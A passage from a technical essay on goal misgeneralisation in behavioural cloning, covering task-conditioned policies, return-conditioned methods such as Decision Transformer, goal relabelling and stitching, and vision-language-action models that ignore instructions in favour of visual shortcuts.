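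Predictions based on an agent's past behaviour can fail in a sufficiently different environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on what that behaviour can reveal about how the agent will act in new environments, even if the agent is guided by a model of the world.

The useful test for the kitchen arm is to change the route as well as the cue. Suppose the lamp is on and someone has moved the drawer half a metre to the left. If the arm finds the drawer and puts the bowl in it, "bowl in the drawer" is a good description of its goal. If it carries the bowl to the drawer's old position and lets go in mid-air, it may have learned to reach a place, as the mouse did, or only to repeat a sequence of movements. Starting the arm from several unusual positions would help separate these explanations.

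### When more skill makes the failure worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that the distinction matters because fixing incompetence can make the pursuit of a wrong goal worse. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that predicts the reward. Improving the first model should make the policy more competent, but if the second is systematically wrong, the policy also becomes better at reaching the wrong outcome.

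A clone usually has no separate models of this kind, but the effect can be the same. Suppose the kitchen arm always follows the lamp and drops the bowl in half its runs. In a hundred crossed tests, where the lamp and the instruction disagree, it delivers 50 bowls to the wrong place. If better data and longer action chunks raise the share of completed runs to 95%, it delivers 95 bowls to the wrong place. Its success rate under the original conditions, where the lamp is right nine times out of ten, rises from 45% to about 86%, so a developer who tested only under those conditions would see a large improvement.

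Pursuing a wrong goal can do more or less harm than incompetence, depending on the outcomes. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a capable one with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The agent with the bad guide, for example, would have lost less by standing still. In the kitchen example, incompetence may do more harm, since a misplaced bowl is easier to put right than a broken one.

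## What is a task input expected to change about the goal?

A task input should let the user's choice determine the goal, so that the policy doesn't have to infer it from the scene. Suppose the kitchen recordings omit the operators' instructions, and 70 of the hundred demonstrations end at the drawer and 30 at the stove. Suppose also that this time the lamp is on equally often in both kinds of run, so it doesn't help predict the destination. When the arm is holding the bowl and both destinations are free, the cloned policy reproduces the operators' frequencies and moves the arm toward the drawer with probability 0.7.

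### A clone without instructions is a mixture

Recordings of several tasks, pooled without labels, train a clone towards

π(a | s) = Σ p(z | s) π(a | s, z), summed over the tasks z.

Here π(a | s, z) is the probability that an expert with task z takes action a in state s, and p(z | s) is the share of recorded visits to s that come from task z. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) restates an older theorem that this clone visits each state as often, on average, as that state appears in the pooled recordings. The theorem covers experts who differ in goals, instructions or habits.

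The weights change during a run. As the arm turns towards the drawer, p(drawer | s) rises to nearly 1, so about 70 of every 100 bowls end up in the drawer.

If users ask for the drawer and the stove equally often, the arm satisfies

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

of their requests. Rebalancing the demonstrations wouldn't help, because 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) is one half for every p. Nor would more demonstrations or a better network, since no policy can beat one half here without some information about the request.

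When the lamp does carry information, the clone uses it. In the original recordings, 45 of the 50 runs with the lamp on were drawer runs, so an unconditioned clone would go to the drawer 90% of the time when the lamp was on, matching the operators' behaviour. An instruction can add only what the scene leaves uncertain, so it can add much less here than when the lamp is uninformative.

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where the mixture formula doesn't apply. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, as the lamp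 does in the kitchen.

### Why squared error can aim between two destinations

A policy trained on squared error doesn't follow the mixture formula, because it averages the recorded movements, as it did with the two sides of the bowl's rim. Suppose the drawer is 30 degrees to the arm's left and the stove 30 degrees to its right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the weighted average,

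0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 degrees to the left,

which takes the bowl towards the bare counter in between. The average squared error of this prediction is 756, compared with 1,080 for always turning towards the drawer, so training favours a direction that no operator ever took.

Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC* that a real network may instead settle on one of the two choices. They tested several clones on Claw, a benchmark in which the policy sees a picture of toy shapes and has to choose a point on any one of them. The average distance from the chosen point to the nearest shape was 4.02 for a squared-error clone and 0.68 for a diffusion policy, which can represent several separate choices.

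A policy can represent several choices without having any information about which one the user wants. Machado and Antonelo also trained clones on 34 routes through a simulated town, without showing them the planned route. From a given starting point, the squared-error clone drove exactly the same path every time. The plain diffusion clone's runs varied, but often only in how soon they failed. A diffusion clone with an additional training signal drove furthest and sometimes took different turns from the same start. It copied the variety in the demonstrations more faithfully, but it still had no input that would let a passenger choose the route.

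### Commands at a junction

Codevilla and colleagues let the passenger or a route planner choose which way the car goes at a junction. They recorded two hours of human driving in a simulated town. When approaching a junction, the driver pressed a button to show whether they would turn left, turn right or go straight. A default command covered ordinary road following. In the tests, a route planner supplied the commands for 50 trips in the same town and 50 in a new one, each between points at least a kilometre apart.

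"End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning" tested two networks that used a driving command. One received the command as an input alongside the image and the car's speed. The other ended in a separate branch for each command, and the command selected the branch. Each branch learned only from moments when the driver had given its command, so this network could not ignore the command.

| | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Kilometres between infractions, training town |
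|---|---|---|---|
| No task input | 20% | about 25% | 5.76 |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 |

The clone with no task input drove the longest distances between infractions in the training town, partly because it could take the simplest route at every junction. It completed few trips because its input didn't indicate which turns led to the destination. In the terms used for the kitchen arm, the command corrected the choice of task far more than it improved the driving.

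The policy with the arrow did badly for a different reason. It received the exact direction of the destination at every step, in training and in testing, but did not learn to convert it into a sequence of turns. It eventually left the road, attempting a shortcut. The arrow gave more information about where the trip should end than the command "turn left" did, but the command was much easier to translate into steering.

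The switch also performed better on a real truck, one-fifth of full size, on a route with 14 junctions. With the switch, the truck missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 interventions per run, compared with 11.1% of turns missed and 2.33 interventions when the command was an ordinary input.

Commands did not protect the policy from distribution shift. About 12 minutes of the simulated recordings showed the driver recovering from deliberate steering disturbances. Without this footage, the switched policy's success rate in the training town fell from 88% to 56%. When Codevilla and colleagues left out random changes to the training images, such as blur and altered brightness, the policy still completed 80% of trips in the training town but none in the new one, even though it received the same kinds of command in both.

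A switch also requires a short, fixed list of commands. Nobody can build a separate branch for every sentence a user might say to a robot, so instructions in ordinary language usually enter the network as an input, which the network may or may not use.

### Does a richer description prevent the wrong goal?

Starace's *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, argues that better task descriptions could reduce goal misgeneralisation. On this account, goal misgeneralisation is a direct result of causal confusion, and it may occur when a misleading cue is easier to learn than the right one. It always involves at least two tasks, the one the designers had in mind and the one the policy pursues. In CoinRun, these are "get the coin" and "run to the end". The policy therefore faces a multi-task problem, and someone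 has to specify which task it should do. A coarse specification may fit several tasks, which leaves room for causal confusion.

Starace prefers this remedy to experiments that intervene on possible causes and to more varied training data. Such experiments become harder as the field relies more on fixed datasets, and more varied data may fail to break a misleading correlation, especially if nobody knows it exists.

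Language should help, the argument continues, because a reward is a single number, while a sentence can combine many details. Starace expresses this in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty about a random quantity. If N is the intended task, the thesis expects

H(N expressed as a reward) < H(N expressed in language) ≤ H(N).

The argument depends on how much uncertainty about the task remains once the policy has the description, rather than on the entropy of the descriptions. Two equally likely tasks have an entropy of 1 bit. If operators phrase each task in eight equally likely ways, their sentences have an entropy of 4 bits, but each sentence still provides only 1 bit of information about which task they mean.

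The thesis also gives a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation for conditioned policies. It starts from a list of tasks, and for each task c it uses a measure M(c) of how well the policy achieves c, such as a success rate. A policy that learned task c₁ successfully in training misgeneralises in a new setting if, for some other task c₂ on the list,

average M(c₂) when told to do c₁ > average M(c₁) when told to do c₁.

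The policy must also pursue c₂ capably, meaning it scores significantly higher on c₂ than on most other tasks in the list. For example, if the kitchen arm gets the stove instruction a hundred times with the lamp on and delivers 85 bowls to the drawer and 8 to the stove, its behaviour meets the definition. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't need mixtures of agents and devices, and it applies to cloning as readily as to reinforcement learning.

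However, the verdict depends on which tasks are on the list. Suppose the list includes "lift the bowl", and the arm lifts the bowl in every run but drops it on the way to the stove in half the runs. The arm then scores 100% for lifting and 50% for the stove, so clumsiness alone satisfies the inequality. The list should contain only mutually exclusive tasks, to separate a wrong goal from incompetence.

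A precise description of the goal doesn't help if the policy can succeed in training without using it. CoinRun's reward already specified the coin exactly, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the policy could succeed by running there. Adding the instruction "get the coin" to every level wouldn't have changed that. The instruction could have helped if earlier training had taught the policy to connect "coin" with coins, or if other instructions in the same levels had required it to go elsewhere.

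*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) describes a test with a simulated robot arm. Each training scene contained only one of the objects that the instructions could refer to, such as a tomato or an apple. The test scenes contained both, so the arm needed the instruction to choose between them. The researchers compared an ordinary language-conditioned clone, which received the image and an encoded instruction, with a system that used the instruction to edit the image. For the second system, they used GPT-4 to identify the objects the instruction referred to, then masked out everything else. The policy saw only the edited image, not the instruction.

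The system that edited the image resolved the ambiguity better than the clone, on average over three kinds of task. The tests also included requests absent from training, such as "Bring me a fruit". One likely reason the clone did worse is that picking up whichever fruit was there had worked throughout training, so it could succeed there while learning little about what the words meant. Peng and colleagues note that if training and testing use only one instruction, a language-conditioned clone reduces to an ordinary one.

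The experiment doesn't show whether the clone ignored the words or failed to match them to objects. It used only 50 demonstrations and 20 test scenes per task, and the simulator supplied perfect outlines of the objects, which a real robot would have to detect. In a further comparison, the policy handled changed colours and added objects less well when it received the relevant features as encoded text instead of a masked image. This suggests that the form of the task information matters as well as its content.

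These results support a weaker version of Starace's argument. A more expressive task input can distinguish more tasks, but it changes the policy's goal only if training makes the policy's actions depend on that input.

### What conditioned cloning can identify

With unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to fit them, conditioned cloning would identify the probability that the expert takes each action a given scene s and task input z, for every combination of s and z in the data. It would identify nothing about other combinations, because the training objective sums only over recorded triples (s, z, a).

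The original kitchen recordings include all four combinations of lamp and instruction, so unlimited data of this kind would show that the operators followed the instruction. With only a hundred recordings, the evidence comes from the ten runs in which the lamp and the instruction disagreed.

A clone can fail on a combination of scene and task input that it never saw in training, even if it saw each one separately. In one experiment, Ghugare and colleagues collected recordings in mazes where each data-gathering policy travelled only within its own region. They then gave clones a destination as the task input and tested them on trips between regions. Every start and every destination appeared in the recordings, but never together in one run. Two standard kinds of clone struggled with these trips, and giving one of them ten times as much data or a deeper network made little difference. Lawson,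 Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, likewise write that a clone "has no guarantees" for such pairs of start and destination.

To conclude that a clone will act correctly on a new combination, developers have to add assumptions:

- *The task input is complete and keeps its meaning.* Together with the observation, it must capture whatever shaped the expert's choice, and "stove" must refer to the same thing in use as in the recordings. Otherwise the clone still has to guess, like the model that didn't know which box held the prize.
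- *Some features are irrelevant.* If the lamp has no bearing on the right action, a stove run with the lamp off also shows what to do with the lamp on.
- *Instructions combine regularly.* A robot that has put a bowl in the drawer and a cup on the stove has the material for putting the cup in the drawer, provided that the choice of object and the choice of destination can vary separately.
- *Similar situations call for similar actions.* Ghugare and colleagues used this assumption to create new training pairs. They looked for a state close to a recorded destination but on a different recording, and made a later point on that second recording the new destination. This improved one kind of clone on five of six maze tasks, but it needs a measure of distance that treats the right states as close. Lawson and colleagues instead trained the network to represent a distant destination much like the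 places on the way to it.
- *The learner generalises accordingly.* Even if the lamp is irrelevant, training must select a policy that treats it as irrelevant from among all those that fit the recordings equally well.

The recordings alone can't confirm these assumptions for combinations they don't contain, although a crossed test can reveal when the assumptions fail. Developers also can't avoid making assumptions by recording every combination, because there are too many. A kitchen with ten on-or-off features and two possible instructions has 2,048 combinations. If the features stay fixed during each demonstration, a hundred demonstrations cover at most a hundred of them.

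## What goes wrong when the task input is a desired outcome?

Many recordings lack a note of what the operator intended, but every complete recording includes its outcome. Developers can label each run afterwards with the return it earned or the state it reached, train a conditioned policy on those labels, and then request a high return or a chosen state. Even poor runs become useful, because each is treated as a demonstration of how to reach its own outcome. The weakness of this method is that the recorded actions may not have caused the outcome.

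### Labels taken from the recordings

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) labels every step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run, and trains a transformer on these labels. When the policy runs, the developer supplies a target return, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the policy has earned 3, the input becomes 7.

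In the Decision Transformer paper's illustration, the recordings are random walks on a small network of points, and each step earns a reward of −1 until the walk reaches the goal. Requesting the highest return produces the shortest path, although no expert demonstrated it. On nine datasets from simulated robots that run, hop and walk, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 46.4 for ordinary cloning and 63.9 for a leading reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets.

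Much of the gain over ordinary cloning seems to come from concentrating on the better runs. Cloning only the best-scoring part of the data often did about as well, although Chen and colleagues could find the right cut-off only by testing the resulting policies. The transformer isn't essential either, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small network with the same return input matches Decision Transformer on most of these robot datasets.

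The goal-state version treats every run as a successful demonstration of reaching wherever it ended up. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) uses this approach to imitate all the trajectories it collects. If the kitchen arm tries to put the bowl on the stove but leaves it on the counter, the run becomes a demonstration of "bowl on the counter". An older method, hindsight experience replay, also relabels runs, but uses the new labels to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that imitating relabelled runs discards some evidence, because the new label doesn't show that those actions were a bad way to get the bowl to the stove.

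### Imitating lucky runs

With unlimited data, a clone conditioned on the return R learns the probabilities given by Bayes' rule:

p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) · p(R | s, a) / p(R | s).

The first factor is how often the recordings contain action a in state s, and the second is how often that action led to R. The formula does not separate results the action reliably produces from results that needed luck.

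Suppose a safe action always pays 6, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recordings contain each action half the time. For a requested return of 10,

p(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

When asked for 10, the policy always gambles and earns 1 on average. When asked for 6, it always chooses the safe action and earns 6. When asked for 0, it gambles again, because only gambling ever earned 0, and it still earns 1 on average.

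This failure can happen without distribution shift. The environment is the same as in the recordings, the clone fits them perfectly, and it uses its task input. Everyone who got 10 in the recordings had gambled and won, so when the clone is asked for 10, it gambles too, but it may not win. More recordings wouldn't fix this, because the people who got 10 in those would also have gambled.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested Decision Transformer on a similar problem. One action always gave a reward of 1, and one of the gambles sometimes gave 1 but lost 2.5 on average. A third of the runs that earned 1 had taken that gamble, so a policy asked for 1 should average about −0.17. Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, whereas the safe action would have earned 1.

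In the example with the safe 6, a developer who knew the right number to request could avoid the problem, but sometimes no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives such a case, shown here with numbers filled in. The developer can request only a win or a loss. A good action wins 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while a bad action wins 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The two actions are equally common among the recorded wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy asked to win picks each half the time. It wins 50% of its games, whereas always picking the good action would win 90%.

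### When requests for a return can be trusted

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded runs earned the requested return.
- Each action has one usual result, and the chance of any other result is at most η.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

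If each step pays between 0 and 1, the policy's average return over T steps then falls short of the request by at most

η · (1/α + 2) · T².

In a fully predictable world η is 0, so the policy achieves exactly the return the developer requests. Otherwise, the guarantee is useful only under demanding conditions. With T = 10, η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recorded run in a hundred earned the requested return (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway.

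High returns can also be too rare to learn from, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the better of two routes has the higher maximum return, but the recorded policy usually performed badly on it. A moderate return is therefore stronger evidence for the worse route, and only returns above that route's maximum point to the better one. For a task of T steps, the number of recordings needed to see such a return grows like 10^(T/2), which is about ten billion for 20 steps.

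A milder form of this problem appeared in a simulation where a point moved around a plane. The reward was +1 for each step in the goal area and -1 for each step in a ring around it. The recorded random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal area, so hardly any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

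Paster and colleagues propose changing the label. They prove that a policy can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does after each action. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because the gamble always succeeded in the runs that earned 10.

Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups and labels each run with its group's average return. One network assigns the groups, and another uses them to predict the environment's next state. The first network learns to make the groups useless for that prediction but informative about the agent's actions. In the example with the safe 6, a successful grouping would put all the gambles together, whether they won or lost. Every gamble would then get the label 1 and every safe choice the label 6, so requesting the highest label would produce the safe action.

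In the gambling task from its own paper, ESPER reached the maximum average score of 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for a value-based method, which estimates the future reward from each state. Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million frames than on 5% of them. However, ESPER needs a fairly good model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings.

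A high recorded return may also reflect the luck of facing a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that an earlier remedy, which labels runs with the return against the strongest opposition, gives accurate labels only when the game itself involves no chance.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that the damage comes from how developers define success. Suppose they mark each run as a success with a probability proportional to its return, so that a run that earned 6 out of 10 counts as a success 60% of the time. In the original example, safe choices then succeed 60% of the time and gambles 10%. A policy that imitates the successes makes the safe choice with probability

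0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86,

and earns about 5.3 on average, up from 3.5 in the recordings. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes defined this way never performs worse than the recorded policy.

A policy that imitates only successful runs may hardly perform better than the recorded one. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recordings contain them equally often, imitating successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Counting only runs above some return as successes can speed up the improvement. In Russo's example with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds picked out the one reliably good action. Thresholds above a certain point favoured volatile actions with poor averages, and performance fell below that of the recorded policy.

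Repeating the process removes much of the remaining shortfall. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that if each round imitates the successes of the previous round's policy, performance approaches the best achievable with the actions the first policy sometimes took. In the game with the rare good action, the share of wins rises from 18% in the recordings to 50%, 82% and 89% over three rounds. The theorem assumes exact updates. In practice, each round requires new runs, so developers lose cloning's advantage of learning from recordings alone.

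The luck problem is smaller for a language model writing a single answer, because each token it chooses is simply added to the text. Russo's analysis therefore covers the common practice of fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers. A conversation is different because the model doesn't control the user's replies.

### When relabelling spoils a good policy

Goal labels have a further problem when the runs come from a policy that already pursues several goals. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that cloning relabelled runs is equivalent to averaging the policy's behaviour in each state over all the goals it was pursuing there, then giving more weight to the actions that more often led to the requested goal. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can worsen it by a larger amount.

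Suppose one action reaches a goal 40% of the time and another reaches it 30% of the time. The existing policy always takes the better action for this goal but takes the other action for a different goal, and the recordings contain both actions equally often. After relabelling, the policy picks the better action with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, so its success rate falls from 40% to about 36%. In an example by Eysenbach and colleagues, the loss was 13%. They prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse, even with unlimited data.

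This is compatible with Russo's guarantee, which compares the new policy with the average behaviour in the recordings. The relabelled policy improves on that average, but it can still be worse than the policy that was pursuing this particular goal. The problem disappears if the policy pursues only one goal while collecting data, because the average is then just the behaviour for that goal.

The remedy is to train a second clone without goals and divide the goal-conditioned clone's action probabilities by the second clone's, which cancels the averaging. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, this raised the median score by only 3%. The median gain was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made the recorded actions uneven, and 62% when they made the requested goals uneven. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are evenly spread.

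### Joining pieces of different recordings

Suppose some kitchen recordings show someone moving a bowl from the cupboard to the counter, and others show someone moving it from the counter to the stove. Together they show how to get the bowl from the cupboard to the stove. But relabelling pairs each state only with states later in the same run, so the clone never trains on an example where the bowl is in the cupboard and the goal is to have it on the stove. Researchers call combining parts of different runs in this way "stitching".

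Value-based methods can stitch recordings together because they work backwards one step at a time. The second set of recordings shows that the counter is a good place from which to reach the stove, and this raises the value of moves that bring the bowl to the counter. A conditioned clone doesn't do this, which explains its trouble with the maze trips between regions described earlier. Ghugare and colleagues had to build new datasets for that test because good scores on the usual maze benchmark didn't require stitching. Most of its test pairs of start and goal already appeared together in the training data.

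A clone can appear to stitch by following the most common behaviour. In one simulation by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, some recorded runs went upwards from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. A small network that received only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods. It moved upwards, like the recorded runs from the start, until it reached states from which other runs led to the goal. Decision Transformer failed because its input included the path it had taken, and no recorded run that began that way had gone to the goal. The small network also failed when the researchers added runs that headed rightwards from the start.

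Recent papers supply the missing connections in different ways. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) trains the clone with an estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal, and requests the highest estimate. *QHyer* (2026) also conditions on estimated values, and its policy reached the goal in a maze where Decision Transformer failed. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) instead changes the robot data. One model proposes short action sequences to connect recorded observations, another predicts whether each would make the connection, and the policy trains on the accepted sequences.

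Larger networks may also help, but the evidence comes from agents that practised in the environment and learned values, not from behavioural cloning. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then tested them on diagonal moves. In this and a related task, enlarging the network that estimates values mattered more than whether it learned by working backwards step by step. With many boxes, performance on the diagonal moves fell quickly, partly because agents left boxes scattered in arrangements they had never seen in training. Because the learners differ, these results don't contradict Ghugare and colleagues' finding that a deeper clone was no better at stitching.

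### Requests outside the data

If a developer requests a return of 20 in the original gambling example, p(R | s, a) is zero for both actions, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The same happens with a return of 8, which nobody earned, although it lies between two recorded returns. The network still produces an action, but the recordings don't determine which one.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance tends to follow the target return up to a point near the best return in the data and then drop sharply. Developers still often set the target too high on purpose. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the starting target for Decision Transformer is usually above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model towards high rewards, although targets that are much too high or too low impair performance.

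Some of these requests are achievable but require stitching. Ghugare and colleagues built a task with two keys, each worth 1, in which every recorded run collected only one. No run had a total of 2, although the recordings showed how to collect each key. Their method of borrowing goals from nearby recordings improved the results on this task too, but closeness is harder to judge from camera images.

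A developer who wants the best performance has to choose the target carefully, because the highest recorded returns may have depended most on luck and anything higher is untested. Developers usually have to try several targets in the environment to find a good one. ESPER's labels reduce the need for these trials because they estimate the average return of each kind of recorded behaviour. In the game 2048, changing the requested label moved the win rate between about 30% and 80%, and the win rate usually stayed close to the one requested.

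## Why might a conditioned policy ignore its task input?

The operator has the instruction before the run starts, so it doesn't depend on luck the way a recorded return does. But a policy can still learn to ignore the instruction, because behavioural cloning trains the policy to use it only as far as it helps predict the recorded actions.

### How much an instruction can add

Write v for what the cameras show and ℓ for the instruction. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) is the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action a, for someone who already sees the scene. It has the same value if the action and the instruction trade places:

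I(ℓ; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v).

The last term can't be negative, so

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Once the scene is known, the information that the instruction adds about the action therefore cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why vision-language-action models (VLAs) ignore their instructions.

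In the kitchen, there are fifty demonstrations of each task, and the value of the instruction depends on how well the lamp predicts the task:

| Runs in which the lamp indicates the right task | Most that the instruction can add |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% (the original recordings) | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The value in the third row, for example, is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14. In the last row, a policy that follows the instruction and a policy that follows the lamp fit every recording equally well.

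The instruction also matters at very few steps. Once the arm has turned towards the drawer, the image shows where it is going, and the instruction adds almost nothing for the rest of the run. *APT* argues that robot data are generally like this, since a long series of images shares one instruction and nearly every image gives it away. It expresses the consequence as a bound on the training loss. Let L_VLA be the lowest possible loss for a policy that receives images and instructions, L_VA the lowest for a policy that receives only images, and ε an upper limit on H(ℓ | v). These two losses are H(a | v, ℓ) and H(a | v), and they differ by exactly the mutual information, so

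L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε.

If the lamp is right in 98% of runs, ε is 0.14 bits, or about 0.10 nats, the unit of the training loss. If the instruction matters at one step in a hundred, ignoring it raises the average loss by only about 0.001 per step.

Lian and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a bound near zero prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. When the bound is zero, a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can fit the recordings equally well. *APT* adds the premise that a policy without language is simpler, so training tends towards it. Whether this is true depends on the network and what it has already learned.

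### Policies that never received an instruction

Lian and colleagues trained VLAs with the instructions hidden, to measure how well a policy can do without them. They used RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, and four ten-task suites from LIBERO. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
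| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each arrangement of objects is paired with only one task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, and the policy without instructions did about as well as one that always performed the same task.

These results show that most of the tasks didn't require instructions, but the full policy may still have used them, because a policy can use information it doesn't need. The full LIBERO policy, which was trained on all four suites together, couldn't have scored 97.4% on Goal if it had ignored its instructions on every task. On RoboCasa, limited skill probably held both policies back. The policy without instructions even scored 70% at putting a bottle in a cabinet, against 46% for the full policy.

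In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies on two large, varied collections of real robot recordings. The action loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without them. They describe these losses as comparable, although the second is more than 50% higher. The policy without instructions almost always failed in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. They treat this as their main evidence for a visual shortcut, a visual feature that predicts the right action in training and is easier to use than the intended rule. But either the lack of instructions or the large environment shift could explain the failure.

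### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

A direct test is to give the full policy a different instruction in the same scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, did this with OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA. On the Goal suite, it completed the new task in 97% of episodes. On the Object suite, where each target has its own set of surrounding objects, it completed the new task in at most 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in at least 97%. A single policy trained on all four suites gave almost the same results, so one network can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another.

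Other studies fit this pattern. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested two small VLAs on Goal by giving them the instruction for a different task, and both performed the instructed task. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three VLAs went back to the scene's original task when the request changed. Others used the instruction to retrieve a memorised location, which is a different problem from ignoring it.

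Deleting the instruction is a weaker test than replacing it with one for a different task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) left the instruction blank and found that OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object hardly changed. This shows that the policy can rely on the scene, but not what it does when the instruction and the scene disagree. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the VLA π0.5 still succeeded in 62% to 72% of Object episodes when the instruction was blank or gibberish. When the instruction named a different task, it completed that task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

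A policy that completes neither task may have ignored the instruction, or it may have reached for the right object and fumbled it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) therefore reports both the success rate and a grounding rate, which is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether making the instruction redundant is enough to make a policy ignore it. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal recordings with a coloured square in the corner of every main camera image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task perfectly, so by the information bound the instruction added no information about the task. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.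 When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

They attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier training, which had taught it to use instructions. Doing so already fitted the new data, so there was little error left from which to learn about the square. The result comes from one architecture and a fairly short fine-tuning run, but it is enough to show that a policy does not always ignore a redundant instruction in favour of another cue. Which cue the policy relies on also depends on which one it can already use.

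### Crossed tests on different models with the same data

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on the same recordings. They chose two LIBERO Spatial tasks with bowls in different places and gave each task its own camera angle during training. In the crossed tests, they paired each instruction with the other task's angle. The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task matching the visual cue instead of the instruction. Here, they counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed.

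The table gives percentages for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs. Two rows are variants of SmolVLA, a small VLA. One uses an older vision-language model (VLM), and the other's action component starts from random instead of pretrained weights.

| | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |
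| SmolVLA, untrained action component | 34 | 4 | 17 |
| SmolVLA, older VLM | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |

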